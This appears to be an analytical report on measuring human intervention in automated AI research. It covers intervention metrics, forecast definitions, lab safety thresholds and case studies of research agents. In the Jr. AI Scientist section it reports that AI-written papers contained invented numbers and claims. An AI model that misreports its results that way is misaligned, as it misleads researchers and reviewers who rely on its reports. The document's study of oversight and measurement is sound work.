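The longest stretch without an intervention in the worked log is nine hours, which happens twice, from hour 13 to hour 22 and from hour 25 to hour 34. This measure shows whether an agent can keep going without help, but the agent may have spent most of a long stretch waiting for a model to train. The measure also doesn't count how often people stepped in during the rest of the project.

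Human time is the total time people spent on interventions. Here it is five hours, or one hour for every 16 hours of human-equivalent work. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* uses a similar measure, the ratio of human steps to agent steps. When interventions are measured by time, the approvals count for little because they took six minutes in all, while reading the five drafts counts for a lot. Important interventions can still be undervalued, since changing the question took only half an hour and a hint like the one in *Pando* might take ten seconds.

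Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, a survey of AI agents for chemistry, propose a mandatory intervention rate:

R_H = N_gate / N_decision

R_H is the number of mandatory human gates (N_gate) divided by the number of consequential decisions in the workflow (N_decision). A mandatory gate is an intervention without which the ordinary workflow cannot continue. For example, AutoLabs writes and corrects laboratory procedures, but a person must verify them before any instrument runs. The worked log has three gates and 60 decisions, so R_H is 3 / 60, or 0.05.

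R_H measures how much the agent depends on permission. Li and colleagues exclude initial constraints, monitoring, later inspection and emergency stops. They also exclude voluntary corrections, because the agent could have continued without them, so a researcher could rewrite the agent's method every hour and still report an R_H of zero. It's unclear whether the agent's questions count. If it had stopped to wait for each of the four answers, those would arguably be gates too, and R_H would rise to 7 / 60, or about 0.12. Li and colleagues also don't specify how large a decision must be to count as consequential, so a rater could double the denominator and halve R_H by splitting each decision in two.

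### Disengagements in self-driving cars

Companies that test self-driving cars have published intervention counts for years. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), California requires them to report disengagements, which happen when the technology fails or the test driver has to take over for safety. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counts any event that ends automated driving as a disengagement, so a routine handover could count under Waymo's definition but not California's.

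The usual rates for self-driving vehicles resemble hours per intervention. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) divides the total distance by the number of interventions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that the best manufacturer in California had 76 disengagements per million miles in 2019. It also warns that driving mainly on highways probably gives a lower rate than driving on crowded city streets, and that different reporting practices can make it impossible to compare companies or years. Similarly, a research agent could get a flattering rate by working mostly on routine experiments.

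The same source describes simulations by Google and Waymo, which suggested that about one in five manual disengagements would have ended in a collision if the driver hadn't taken over. Research teams could try something similar by returning to the moment before an intervention and letting the agent continue without it. If the results came out the same, the intervention was probably unnecessary. Teams would need several reruns for each intervention, because an agent can make different choices each time.

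An older formula, from *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), charges six seconds for every intervention:

autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 seconds / elapsed seconds) × 100

If each intervention counts as six seconds, ten interventions in ten minutes give a score of 90%. Counting the same time for every intervention is reasonable when each one consists of taking the wheel, re-centering the car and restarting the system. It would make little sense for the worked log, where a signature took two minutes and the choice among drafts took three hours. With the actual times, the score would be (1 − 5/40) × 100, or 87.5%.

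### Human involvement across a company

Chan and colleagues propose some measures that cover a whole company, so they can detect human involvement that a project log leaves out. One uses software to track how researchers divide their time between primary research, such as writing code, and directing, reviewing or debugging AI systems. This would include time spent writing briefs but miss time spent thinking away from the computer, and it couldn't measure the mental effort a review took.

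Another way is to survey staff about major decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run. The questions include whether AI generated the options that people chose from and whether people adopted its recommendations without significant changes. The researcher's choice of a draft would be an example of choosing from AI-generated options. The answers are subjective, and Chan and colleagues note that staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

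They also suggest recording defects in AI-generated work by how much human review the work received. This could help show whether few interventions reflect good work or missed problems. Their proposed permission lists are less informative on their own, because managers might grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them.

### Help that moves into the brief

Now suppose that the researcher had anticipated the agent's four questions and both method corrections, and had written all six into the brief. She would have contributed the same content, but most of the measures would change:

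| Measure | Original log | Answers and corrections in the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 13 | 7 |
| Without approvals and repairs | 8 | 2 |
| Corrections, changed question and choice only | 4 | 2 |
| Human-equivalent hours per intervention | 6.2 | 11.4 |
| Longest stretch without an intervention | 9 hours | 16 hours |
| Human time after launch | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| R_H | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The agent looks almost twice as independent by the raw count and four times as independent by the broadest steering count. R_H stays the same because it never included the answers or corrections. R_H could rise slightly, to 3 / 54, if the rater no longer counted the six matters as decisions in the workflow. Human time would stay at five hours if the log included preparation and writing the six instructions beforehand took just as long.

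Fujimura's project shows how much a brief can influence what an agent studies. The logs of his five runs contain no research advice and no requests for permission. But during development, small changes to the instructions coincided with large changes in the agent's choice of topics. While the instructions limited it to computer science, it chose topics such as computer caches and document retrieval. Fujimura then removed the limit and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, and 14 of the agent's next 15 candidate questions were about society. He changed other instructions at the same time, so the sentence may not explain the whole shift. He argues that his approach makes the human choice of research area "small, explicit and testable". That seems true of the research area, but his long procedure for choosing a question also contains guidance that a supervisor might otherwise give during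 the project.

There is a good argument for treating some of this preparation differently. A brief that tells the agent how to handle near-identical documents helps with one project, whereas general advice on checking results can help with hundreds. Fei and colleagues therefore split the total number of interventions, H, into two parts:

H = H_cap + H_run

H_cap counts one-time fixes that people turn into reusable instructions, and H_run counts the oversight that each new project needs. Of the 16 interventions in the study, H_cap includes three technical corrections and one rule about method, and H_run includes the other 12. If the four fixes worked permanently, ten similar projects would need an average of 12.4 interventions each rather than 16.

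The fixes didn't recur within the study, but one project isn't enough to show that they would work in the next. The rule about method was also more than a technical fix. It required the system to reject simulated surfaces above a certain energy threshold, and it removed eight results from the analysis. A later project that used the rule would still rely on a human judgment, even though that judgment wouldn't appear in its log.

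### Three kinds of threshold

The strictest threshold is zero interventions after launch. It avoids disputes over which acts are important and doesn't require an estimate of the project's length. The worked log fails with 13 interventions and would still fail with seven. To reach zero, the researcher could write a script that restarts servers, approve all the training runs in advance and have another AI choose the draft. The script and the AI would replace some of her work, but she would still approve the runs, only earlier.

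The researcher could also reach zero more easily by stopping the agent at hour 23, putting the new question and everything she has learned into a new brief, and launching again. The last log would omit all the earlier interventions. Counting from the first launch of the project would prevent this. She could also start many runs and report only one that happened to need no help, so every run should be reported. Li and colleagues propose a measure that would help here, the loop-completion rate, which is the share of all runs that complete a feedback loop without a mandatory gate. Their autonomy levels likewise require a system to succeed in a set share of tasks rather than once.

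A limit of zero interventions discourages people from correcting mistakes, even when everyone follows it honestly. A researcher who notices an error at hour 12 has to either accept a worse paper or correct the error and fail the test.

A budget allows a limited number of interventions, which could be fixed per project or grow with the amount of work. A fixed budget ignores the length of the project, and a team could get around it by dividing one project into several. A scaled budget of one intervention per ten hours of human-equivalent work would allow eight in the worked project. The original log would fail, and the version with the longer brief would pass.

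People can game a scaled budget through either the number of interventions or the estimated human hours. The researcher could save up her corrections and send them in one message, which might also make the research worse because the agent would continue with a known error in the meantime. Or she could claim the project would have taken a person 130 hours, which would put 13 interventions within the limit. An independent estimate made before launch would make it harder to inflate the hours.

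The remaining option is to ban certain types of intervention, such as method corrections, changed questions and choices among runs, and allow any number of approvals and repairs. This fits a claim about research judgment better than a total does, because people can keep the equipment running without affecting the result. The worked log would fail because of four acts: two corrections, the changed question and the choice among drafts. Moving the corrections into the brief would still leave the other two violations.

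A ban is weak because it depends on how interventions are labeled. If answers are allowed, an agent can ask its researcher which of two methods she prefers. If approvals are allowed, she can reject plans until the agent proposes the one she wants. Labels can also hide influence when they are applied honestly. Safdar and Saadeldin describe all their interventions as strategic and report that the agent made every tactical decision, including which hypotheses to test. Yet the agent's later hypotheses included adaptations of all five directions they had offered as examples. They acknowledge that this list shaped the agent's work, but a ban on tactical interventions would have allowed it. Publishing the full text of every message, along with what the agent did before and after it, would let outsiders classify each intervention by its effect. In the worked log, for example, they could see that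 the researcher's answer about model sizes was also a decision about method.

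## Definitions used in forecasts, company goals and safety policies

Company goals, public forecasts and safety policies all rely on some definition of automated research. Most of these definitions describe the human role in a short phrase, and few set a numerical limit.

### OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the tasks are "well-defined", people still set the direction and probably do much of the experimental design. The definition doesn't specify which stages of research the system must handle, so a system that could only debug code might qualify as easily as one that could run a whole study.

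The definition also allows any amount of direction from the researcher, so OpenAI's announcement is consistent with its report that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one intervention. The company relied on its own measurements and set no required success rate, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had missed the goal.

Earlier descriptions of the same goal suggest different amounts of independence. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (eWeek) traces the deadline to October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an "intern-level AI research assistant". In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) called it an "autonomous AI research intern". The difference may come from journalists' paraphrases rather than a change at OpenAI. Even so, someone who bet on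 an autonomous intern in March could reasonably dispute the result in September.

OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. The change from direction to supervision resembles the step from AL3 to AL4 in Epoch AI's rubric, but OpenAI doesn't specify which decisions the system would take over. At present, people at OpenAI also decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy models.

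Suppose that in March 2028 the system proposes 100 ideas, OpenAI's staff pick three, and the system turns one of them into a better training method. OpenAI could declare the goal reached because the system advanced deep learning under supervision. A critic could answer that the staff made the most important research decision by choosing which ideas to pursue.

### Clark's forecast of an AI-built successor

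In *Automating AI Research*, published in his newsletter in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a probability of at least 60% that "no-human-involved AI R&D" would happen by the end of 2028, and 30% for 2027. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he expects to conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency that only human invention can fix.

Clark's wording of the event varies. At the start of the essay, it is a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and near the end, it is a frontier model "able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". Training a successor might only require an existing recipe and a larger budget, which would cover building and running experiments. Research and development without people would also include deciding what to try. Clark separates the two, and thinks AI can already automate much of AI engineering,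 perhaps all of it, but is unsure how much of the research it can automate.

"No-human-involved" appears to mean zero human interventions, but Clark doesn't specify when counting starts. The starting point matters because any successor would depend on code, data and training methods that people had developed earlier. He also doesn't say who would decide whether the forecast had come true, and "could plausibly" doesn't require a demonstration. If a company's model seemed capable of training its successor, but company rules required a person to approve every large training run, the forecast might be correct even though nobody had seen a model train its successor without human involvement.

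In some of Clark's main evidence, people set the agents' goals. In PostTrainBench, experimenters give an agent a small language model and a benchmark, and the agent trains the model to score higher. As of April 2026, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had trained. In an Anthropic experiment, agents found techniques for supervising AI systems that beat a human baseline, but a researcher had given them the research direction. Clark argues that most progress comes from methodical engineering rather than radical ideas, so AI systems may be able to advance themselves without being very creative. If he is right, the lack of evidence that AI systems can set research directions matters less for his forecast, but it still matters for whether the phrase "no-human-involved" applies.

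The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a narrower milestone called an automated coder, an AI system that could take over all the coding at a leading AI company. People could still choose the experiments and interpret the results. It would be hard to judge whether the milestone had been met at a company whose engineers no longer wrote code but spent their days specifying and reviewing what AI agents wrote.

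### Questions about AI authors

Public forecasting questions need written rules because the rules decide who wins and loses. The easiest rules to apply are about who is listed as an author on a paper. Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events, ran a market called *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025?* (2025). It would have resolved Yes if a paper at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences, had listed an AI as an author before January 1, 2026. Preprints didn't count. The market resolved No.

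Anyone can check a paper's author list, but it gives almost no information about autonomy. A person could do all the research and add an AI's name, or put their own name on a paper that an agent produced alone. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question titled *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published*, which lists the same three conferences in its title and has a deadline of 2028. In June 2026, its 118 forecasters put the chance at 63%.

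These forecasts also depend on whether conferences allow AI-written papers. NeurIPS (2026) required papers in its position paper track to be "substantially human-written", with AI used only for copy-editing and similar changes. The rule covers only that track, which publishes arguments rather than experiments, but a ban on AI authors across all three conferences would resolve the question No even if agents had become excellent researchers.

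The Metaculus question *When will an AI-written paper first get published* (2022) covers the 50 highest-ranked scientific journals. In August 2025, the median prediction of its 23 forecasters was September 2028. "AI-written" describes only the text, as does the label on Sakana's workshop paper, so the paper on duplicates would seem to qualify if one of those journals accepted it.

### Questions that limit human help

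The definition closest to a limit on interventions comes from a $1,000 bet between two people, which is the subject of the Manifold prediction market *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* Three judges examine the top 20 AI research papers of December 2026. A paper counts if an agent received a single high-level goal and carried out the whole pipeline, from literature review to writing. People may only "approve, reject, or minimally redirect at natural checkpoints". The market resolves Yes if at least ten of the 20 papers count. In March 2026, the market probability of Yes was 11%.

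The "key test" is whether someone could condense the human contribution into "fewer than 10 short natural-language instructions across the entire project". This limits the content of the help rather than the number of messages, so sending corrections in one batch wouldn't lower the total. But the judges have a lot of freedom in deciding what to count. The larger duplicates project had 13 interventions. If the judges ignored the approvals and repairs, eight would remain, and the initial question would bring the total to nine, so the project would pass. If they counted everything, the total would be 14 and it would fail. They would also have to decide whether picking one of five drafts is an "instruction".

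The judges would need information that papers rarely contain. Few researchers publish every message they send to an agent, and a log wouldn't show how many abandoned projects preceded the paper. The rules don't define the "top" 20 papers, and the market named only one judge, with the other two still to be chosen.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, restricts what people may contribute but does not cap the number of interventions. In 2025 it predicted that an agent would make a meaningful scientific discovery end to end, from hypothesis to experiment to paper. Under the criteria in State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?*, people may choose the general field and give the agent access to equipment, but they "cannot quietly supply the central idea". The people who made the prediction also grade it. They treat independent reproduction, expert validation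 and acceptance by a serious venue as the strongest evidence.

They place Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve just below the threshold. It found a way to multiply certain 4×4 matrices in 48 steps, the first improvement in that setting since 1969, but people had chosen the problem and written the program that scored each attempt. It would be harder to classify a case in which an agent proposed 50 hypotheses and a person told it which one to pursue. The person didn't supply the idea, but the agent might never have made the discovery without that choice.

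Manifold's *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run* covers only the running of experiments. It requires OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind to state publicly, by the end of 2027, that an agent started and managed a training run. People can give permission at the start but can't review individual steps or changes to the training settings. The run doesn't count if it needs a person's approval to resume after the agent pauses it. The agent must also choose at least one important setting itself.

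These rules restrict approvals but not voluntary help. An engineer could apparently send the agent advice every hour, as long as the agent could continue without her approval. A $3 million run would cause a dispute, because the question's title sets the minimum at $1 million and its detailed criteria set it at $10 million. An automated system generated the question from the paper by Chan and colleagues. The question is resolved using the companies' statements, so it would resolve No if a company kept its autonomous run secret.

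Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave an 85% chance that by the end of 2029 an AI would be able to produce a number theory paper good enough for *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The AI would receive "no detailed guidance" relevant to the mathematics and could use at most $100,000 of computing power per paper. The mathematician Daniel Litt would judge the quality. The spending limit matters because a large enough budget could pay for thousands of failed attempts. "Detailed" is open to interpretation, since a one-line hint can contain the idea that solves a problem.

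Other forecasting questions measure the AI's ability instead of the human's role. One on Manifold concerns when an AI will be better at AI research than the average human researcher who doesn't use AI. It covers the whole job, from new ideas to code reviews and papers, but specifies no test. Manifold's *Will AI outperform the best human expert on machine learning R&D?* requires a score above 1.27 on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. That score is easy to check, but the agent is given the tasks, so a high score can't show whether it would choose worthwhile research questions.

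### Defining progress by acceleration

Another approach measures how much AI speeds up the people who develop it. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (Greenblatt, 2024) defines a speed-up of Y times as a benefit to an AI company equal to "having its employees run Y times faster". The baseline is the AI systems publicly available in January 2023. The definition assumes the company can spend as much on running its AI assistants as it does on salaries, and has a reasonable period, such as six months, to fit them into its work.

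Greenblatt uses this measure for two levels of capability, 3x and 10x. Above them he places AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, at least twice as fast and within a factor of five of their cost, and then AI that is far superior to people in general. He separates faster labor from faster progress, because research also needs computing power. His rough estimate is equivalent to:

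overall speed-up = 3/5 + 2/5 × [1 + (Y − 1) × (1 − b)]

Here, 2/5 is the share of AI progress that he attributes to software, and b is the fraction of the gain that researchers lose because computing power is limited. With a threefold gain in labor (Y = 3) and b = 0.25, progress would be 1.6 times as fast. It would be 1.8 times as fast with b = 0 and 1.4 times as fast with b = 0.5.

Measuring acceleration avoids the need to count interventions or decide which of them are steering. An agent that asks 40 questions a day can still triple a team's productivity, while a month of autonomous work on a worthless idea adds nothing. A forecaster who mainly cares about the pace of AI progress may therefore find acceleration more useful than autonomy. Acceleration is measured across the whole research pipeline, because speeding up one stage helps only as much as the other stages allow.

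However, the definition depends on a comparison that nobody can observe. No leading AI company has a second staff that works at several times human speed with only the AI systems available in January 2023. Employees can estimate the difference, but METR (2025), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, notes significant disagreement about what even the available measurements of AI research ability mean. The definition also doesn't specify who decides whether it has been met, and it can't classify a single project because the speed-up applies to a whole company.

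It is also unclear which work to include. In the comments on Greenblatt's post, a reader noted that companies use older AI systems to generate training data and grade answers for new ones. If current training methods wouldn't work without this, the older systems might already count as more than a twofold speed-up, even if they hardly helped any researcher. Greenblatt replied that he meant work that employees would otherwise do or typically do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise. He suggested a narrower version covering only research engineering, which experiments could test by comparing engineers with and without AI. The reader then objected that an AI might be mediocre at engineers' usual tasks but so good at mass-producing training exercises that progress accelerated sharply anyway.

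Measuring acceleration doesn't entirely replace defining autonomy, because a company with a tenfold speed-up might still stop making progress if its researchers left. Greenblatt later wrote that he wished he had included full automation of AI research as a separate level.

### Thresholds in safety policies

Safety policies use these definitions to set thresholds, and a company commits to stronger safeguards if it finds that a model is above one. In 2025, the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used both automation and acceleration as criteria.

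Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for a model that could "fully automate" the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and a higher one for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. "Fully automate" seems to exclude human help, but entry-level researchers receive assignments and corrections from senior colleagues. An agent that needed as much supervision as a new employee would therefore arguably meet the lower threshold. The wording doesn't make clear whether an agent that needed twice as much would also meet it.

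OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its "High" level at the equivalent of giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. That level allows unlimited interventions, since people work with assistants all day. The "Critical" level was fully automated AI research, which could be shown by either a superhuman research agent or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That speedup could occur while people still made many of the decisions.

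Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set separate thresholds for acceleration and automation. The first concerned AI that had substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates. The second concerned AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at a comparable cost. The cost condition excludes a system that could replace a team only at a much higher cost.

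Under all three policies, the company made the assessment itself. Companies also revise these policies, so a forecast that refers to a threshold should include the policy's version.

### A draft forecast question

The following question combines a limit on human help with a test of quality:

*By December 31, 2028, will an AI system pass at least five of ten machine learning research projects in a public trial that meets these conditions?*

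1. Before the trial, the organizers name three judges with no financial interest in the developer. The developer then freezes the system, including all its instructions.
2. The judges choose ten broad topics and describe each in at most 50 words. The system gets one launch per topic, and all ten launches count.
3. For each topic, the system chooses a question, designs, builds and runs the experiments, analyzes the results and writes a paper.
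4. Nobody makes a steering intervention after launch. People may make up to ten other interventions per project, such as repairs and approvals. A person whom the judges appoint handles the approvals and answers only yes or no, and a refusal ends the project as a failure.
5. Each project uses at most $100,000 of computing power at market prices, including abandoned attempts.
6. The developer publishes every message between people and the system. A project with an incomplete log fails.
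7. A project passes if at least two judges would accept the paper for the main program of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, and an independent team reproduces its main result.

*The question resolves No if no such trial has reported its results by the deadline.*

Freezing the system before the judges choose the topics prevents the developer from moving help into the brief. The frozen instructions may contain general research advice, but the developer can't write them around a promising idea. Fifty words are enough to name an area such as "training data for small language models" but leave little room for a plan. Counting all ten launches prevents the developer from reporting only its successes, and a pass mark of five means one lucky result isn't enough.

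The list of stages includes choosing a question, so the duplicates study would fail even if its agent had needed no help. A forecaster who cares only about execution could have the judges supply the questions. The ban on steering covers the help most likely to change a result. The limit of ten stops people from keeping an unreliable system running with constant repairs. An independent person handles approvals because the developer would have a reason to approve a dangerous request rather than lose a project.

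The spending limit, which follows Ren and Khoja's, lets the system choose among its own drafts but restricts how many it can pay for. The published messages let outsiders check whether an apparent repair contained research advice. Relying on the judges' acceptance keeps the test from depending on conference rules about AI authors, and requiring reproduction guards against papers that are persuasive but wrong. These numbers are judgment calls, and a stricter forecaster could require eight passes or allow no repairs.

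The last clause is the weakest. Computing power alone could cost $1 million, and a developer with a capable system might see no reason to enter. The question could therefore resolve No either because agents failed or because nobody held the trial. A second question, on whether any such trial will take place by the deadline, would let forecasters give separate probabilities for these two outcomes.

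## What people did in published "end-to-end" projects

Developers of "end-to-end" research systems rarely publish a full log of what people did, but their papers often contain enough detail to reconstruct part of one. For instance, some of the best evidence about The AI Scientist comes from the author contribution statement. Like a case report in medicine, such a reconstruction can show in detail what happened in one project, but not how common it is.

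### The AI Scientist

Sakana's The AI Scientist proposes research ideas, searches the literature, writes and runs code, analyzes the results and writes a paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the system, which people have to prepare for in different ways.

For the first version, people choose a subfield of machine learning and supply a code template, a working program that trains a model with a well-known method. One template trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system proposes variations on the template's experiment, rates them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and drops any that closely resemble published work. It then plans up to five experiments and edits the code to run them. If an experiment crashes, the system reads the error message and tries up to four times to fix the code. People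 don't have to make these repairs, but they have already decided much of the design by supplying the template.

The second version, AI Scientist-v2, writes its own starting code and improves it through a tree search. Each branch is a different version of the experiment, and the system works on several at once, either trying to repair a version that crashed or trying to improve one that worked. The search has four stages: getting a prototype to run, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which ones matter. At the end of each stage, a language model selects the version to continue from, a decision that a supervisor might otherwise make.

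People still do preparatory work for this version. Its prompts list ten example datasets, and people can download others and add instructions for using them. The prompts also contain guidelines for each section of the paper, with variants for particular workshops.

### How three papers reached a workshop

The paper that Stanford HAI lists as the first "fully AI-generated" one to pass peer review came from an experiment at an ICLR 2025 workshop. The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, covered the limits of deep learning and ideas that had failed to overcome them. Lu and colleagues prompted AI Scientist-v2 with the workshop's theme and had it generate ideas, experiments and papers.

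The researchers then "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage" and chose three papers to submit. They judged whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and implemented the idea correctly, and whether the formatting was right. According to the statement of contributions, three researchers read "many" generated papers to select the submissions and checked the code behind them. One of the three had also tailored the system to the workshop. Nobody edited the ideas, code or text of the three papers.

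The filtering decisions were steering interventions, because people chose which ideas and experiments the system would continue with and which results would become public. Lu and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, since without it the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. That is a fair defense of the claim that AI wrote the papers, but a laboratory without those three researchers would need another way to find the papers worth submitting.

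The system's own Automated Reviewer, a language model that grades papers, would probably be a poor substitute. Someone picking three sound papers from a large pile needs above all to keep bad ones out, and the Automated Reviewer would have accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected from its 2025 submissions. Human reviewers accepted 17% of such papers, though that figure comes from a different conference and year. Lu and colleagues emphasize a more favorable measure, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to mistakes on good and bad papers and on which the software and the human reviewers both scored 66%.

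One of the three submissions received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones. The researchers withdrew the successful paper, as they had planned to do with all three. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it otherwise.

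The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, so acceptance was not a demanding test. One of the system's three papers was accepted. Exactly one acceptance would happen about 19% of the time if each paper had a 70% chance, and about 44% of the time if each had a 30% chance. The result therefore fits a system whose screened papers were clearly worse than the typical submission, but three papers are too few to be confident.

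The workshop's theme may have helped too. The successful paper reported a negative result, which the workshop welcomed, so the system didn't need an idea that worked. Lu and colleagues reviewed the three papers themselves and concluded that one met the standard for a workshop and none met that for the main conference.

### Anthropic's alignment project

People had a smaller role during the research in a project that Anthropic published in April 2026. Its agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This is an open problem in AI safety, and it matters because people may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

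Anthropic measured progress between two fixed points. The floor was how well the weak supervisor performed on its own, and the ceiling was how well the strong model performed when trained on correct answers. The measure is the share of the gap between them that a method recovers:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the floor is 60 points and the ceiling is 80. A method that scores 70 recovers half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, which would be 64.6 points on this invented scale. The agents recovered 97%, or 79.4 points.

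The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. Two people each working a 40-hour week would have worked about 80 hours. The agents did better, but people might have closed more of the gap with ten times as long. The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases.

In Anthropic's project, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment, ran the tests and shared their findings with each other. Anthropic calls this an open-ended research project run "end to end" and says setting the direction was "the only meaningful role a human played". People may also have helped in ways Anthropic didn't consider meaningful. The article doesn't give the number of messages, restarts or approvals after launch, or identify who decided which result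 to report and who tested it on larger models.

The rubric is also part of the reason the agents needed so little help. Each time an agent tried a method, it could see from the score whether the method was an improvement. Without a score, a supervisor might have to give that feedback in dozens of messages. Writing a good rubric counts as preparation rather than intervention, but the rubric continues to influence the research long after launch.

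### pAI/MSc and the ten-steer target

Many research questions have no score that an agent can check by itself. In *pAI/MSc*, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) argue that many recent successes with agents depended on a narrow task, quick feedback and an automatic measure of success. Research on machine learning theory often lacks all three, since an expert may need days to check a proof and it may take years to learn whether the proof was important.

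The pAI/MSc system turns a person's hypothesis into a draft paper. It isn't meant to come up with the hypothesis or to remove people from the process. It aims to turn a strong hypothesis into a serious academic article in "at most 10 human steers". In its authors' experience, doing this with today's leading models usually takes around 1,000 prompts, if it is possible at all.

Abdelmoneum and colleagues define a steer as a deliberate human intervention that changes the "direction, constraints, or scope of a run". This is close to the definition of a steering intervention, and restarting a crashed server would not use up any of the ten. It is less clear whether the initial task specification would. They list it among the ways to steer the system, so a strict rater might leave the researcher only nine steers after launch.

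They also express the target as reducing the amount of instruction from about a million tokens to about a thousand. A token is a short piece of text, and a thousand tokens is roughly 750 words. They treat the two targets as equivalent, but a researcher could meet the first and miss the second by sending ten messages of several thousand words each. It would be better to use both, since a limit on text alone would allow a hundred short hints.

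The system replaces some human steering with arguments between agents. At the start, one agent pushes for practical relevance, another for mathematical rigor and a third for a clear story, and they must settle their disagreements in a plan. The agent that reviews the literature assumes that the main claim is already known and searches for proof that it is. An internal reviewer can't score a draft above 4 if the draft has any of five defects, such as missing results or claims without evidence. When further work seems unlikely to add much, the software encourages the agents to stop and ask for human steering.

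Ten steers is a target, and Abdelmoneum and colleagues don't report a count for any finished paper. They list the number of human interventions among the things a future evaluation should measure. They also say that after the system stops and before the paper is submitted, its human owner should check that the result is new, confirm that the comparisons are fair, repeat at least one key experiment, check a sample of the citations, revise the abstract by hand and have an expert read the draft. Revising the abstract could change how the paper interprets its results. A project could therefore stay within ten steers and still take up several days of a researcher's time.

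### Jr. AI Scientist

People can also give the system a paper to improve on instead of a hypothesis. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system modeled on a new research student whose mentor assigns an existing paper. The system identifies the paper's limitations, proposes an improvement, runs experiments until it beats the original method, and writes up the result.

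People choose the baseline paper and supply its text, source files and code. Miyai and colleagues also made small changes to the code so that the system could run each experiment and plot the results with standard commands. They used three baseline papers from respected venues. They needed the original authors' permission and chose papers whose experiments required little computing power. Two of the three came from Miyai's earlier research.

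Jr. AI Scientist's starting material may explain part of its success. Miyai and colleagues compared AI-written papers using DeepReviewer, a language model that grades papers from 1 to 10. Papers from AI Scientist-v2, which starts from a general idea, averaged 2.75, those from the template-based version averaged 3.30, and those from Jr. AI Scientist averaged 5.75. These scores are consistent with more preparation leading to better papers. But Jr. AI Scientist also used a newer coding agent, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the starting material from that of the software. The comparison with AI Scientist-v2 also included only three papers from each system.

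The published average also depends on selection. The system wrote six papers for each of three baselines, and an author who knew the baseline well picked one from each group of six. Miyai and colleagues also reported the average for all 18 papers, which was 5.30, so selection raised the average by 0.45.

For one baseline, the author chose a paper that scored 6 over two that scored 6.25 and 6.50. The author compared the papers' text with the code and results and found more invented numbers and claims in the two rejected papers. Removing the person from this step would have raised the average score and made the papers less accurate.

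Miyai and colleagues describe human involvement as limited to "verifying the outputs". That seems fair for what happened after launch, if verification includes choosing which papers to present. The team submitted papers from an earlier version of the system to Agents4Science, a conference that requires an AI as the main author. Its AI reviewers rejected the papers and criticized their small improvements, limited novelty and lack of comparisons with other methods. Miyai and colleagues accept these criticisms and expect that more original ideas and better comparisons would require people to intervene.

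### Human entry points in 24 systems

These four projects could be unusual, so a larger sample helps. Ding and colleagues, whose survey also rates systems by autonomy level, searched three sources of research papers for work on AI research agents published from 2023 to June 2026. They found 125 distinct records, added a few older or related systems for contrast, and kept 35 works after screening. They then read 26 in full, and 24 of those described a system that someone could run.

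Of those 24 systems, 21 had at least one disclosed human entry point, meaning a place where a person contributes to the work. People supplied a topic or seed idea, a template or a baseline, or approved individual steps. Two of the three systems with no disclosed entry point only review papers. The third, LLM-AutoSciLab, forms hypotheses and tests them in a loop, but Ding and colleagues list benchmark tests as its evaluation, so whoever built the tests presumably chose the problems.

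Of the 24 systems, 21 have an entry point for people, but most of the human involvement comes before launch. In the survey's full table, 20 systems receive a topic from a person, and six use a template. Only nine are listed as having people approve individual steps. For the other 12 systems with an entry point, every contribution in the table is part of the initial brief, so a count of interventions would include none of them.

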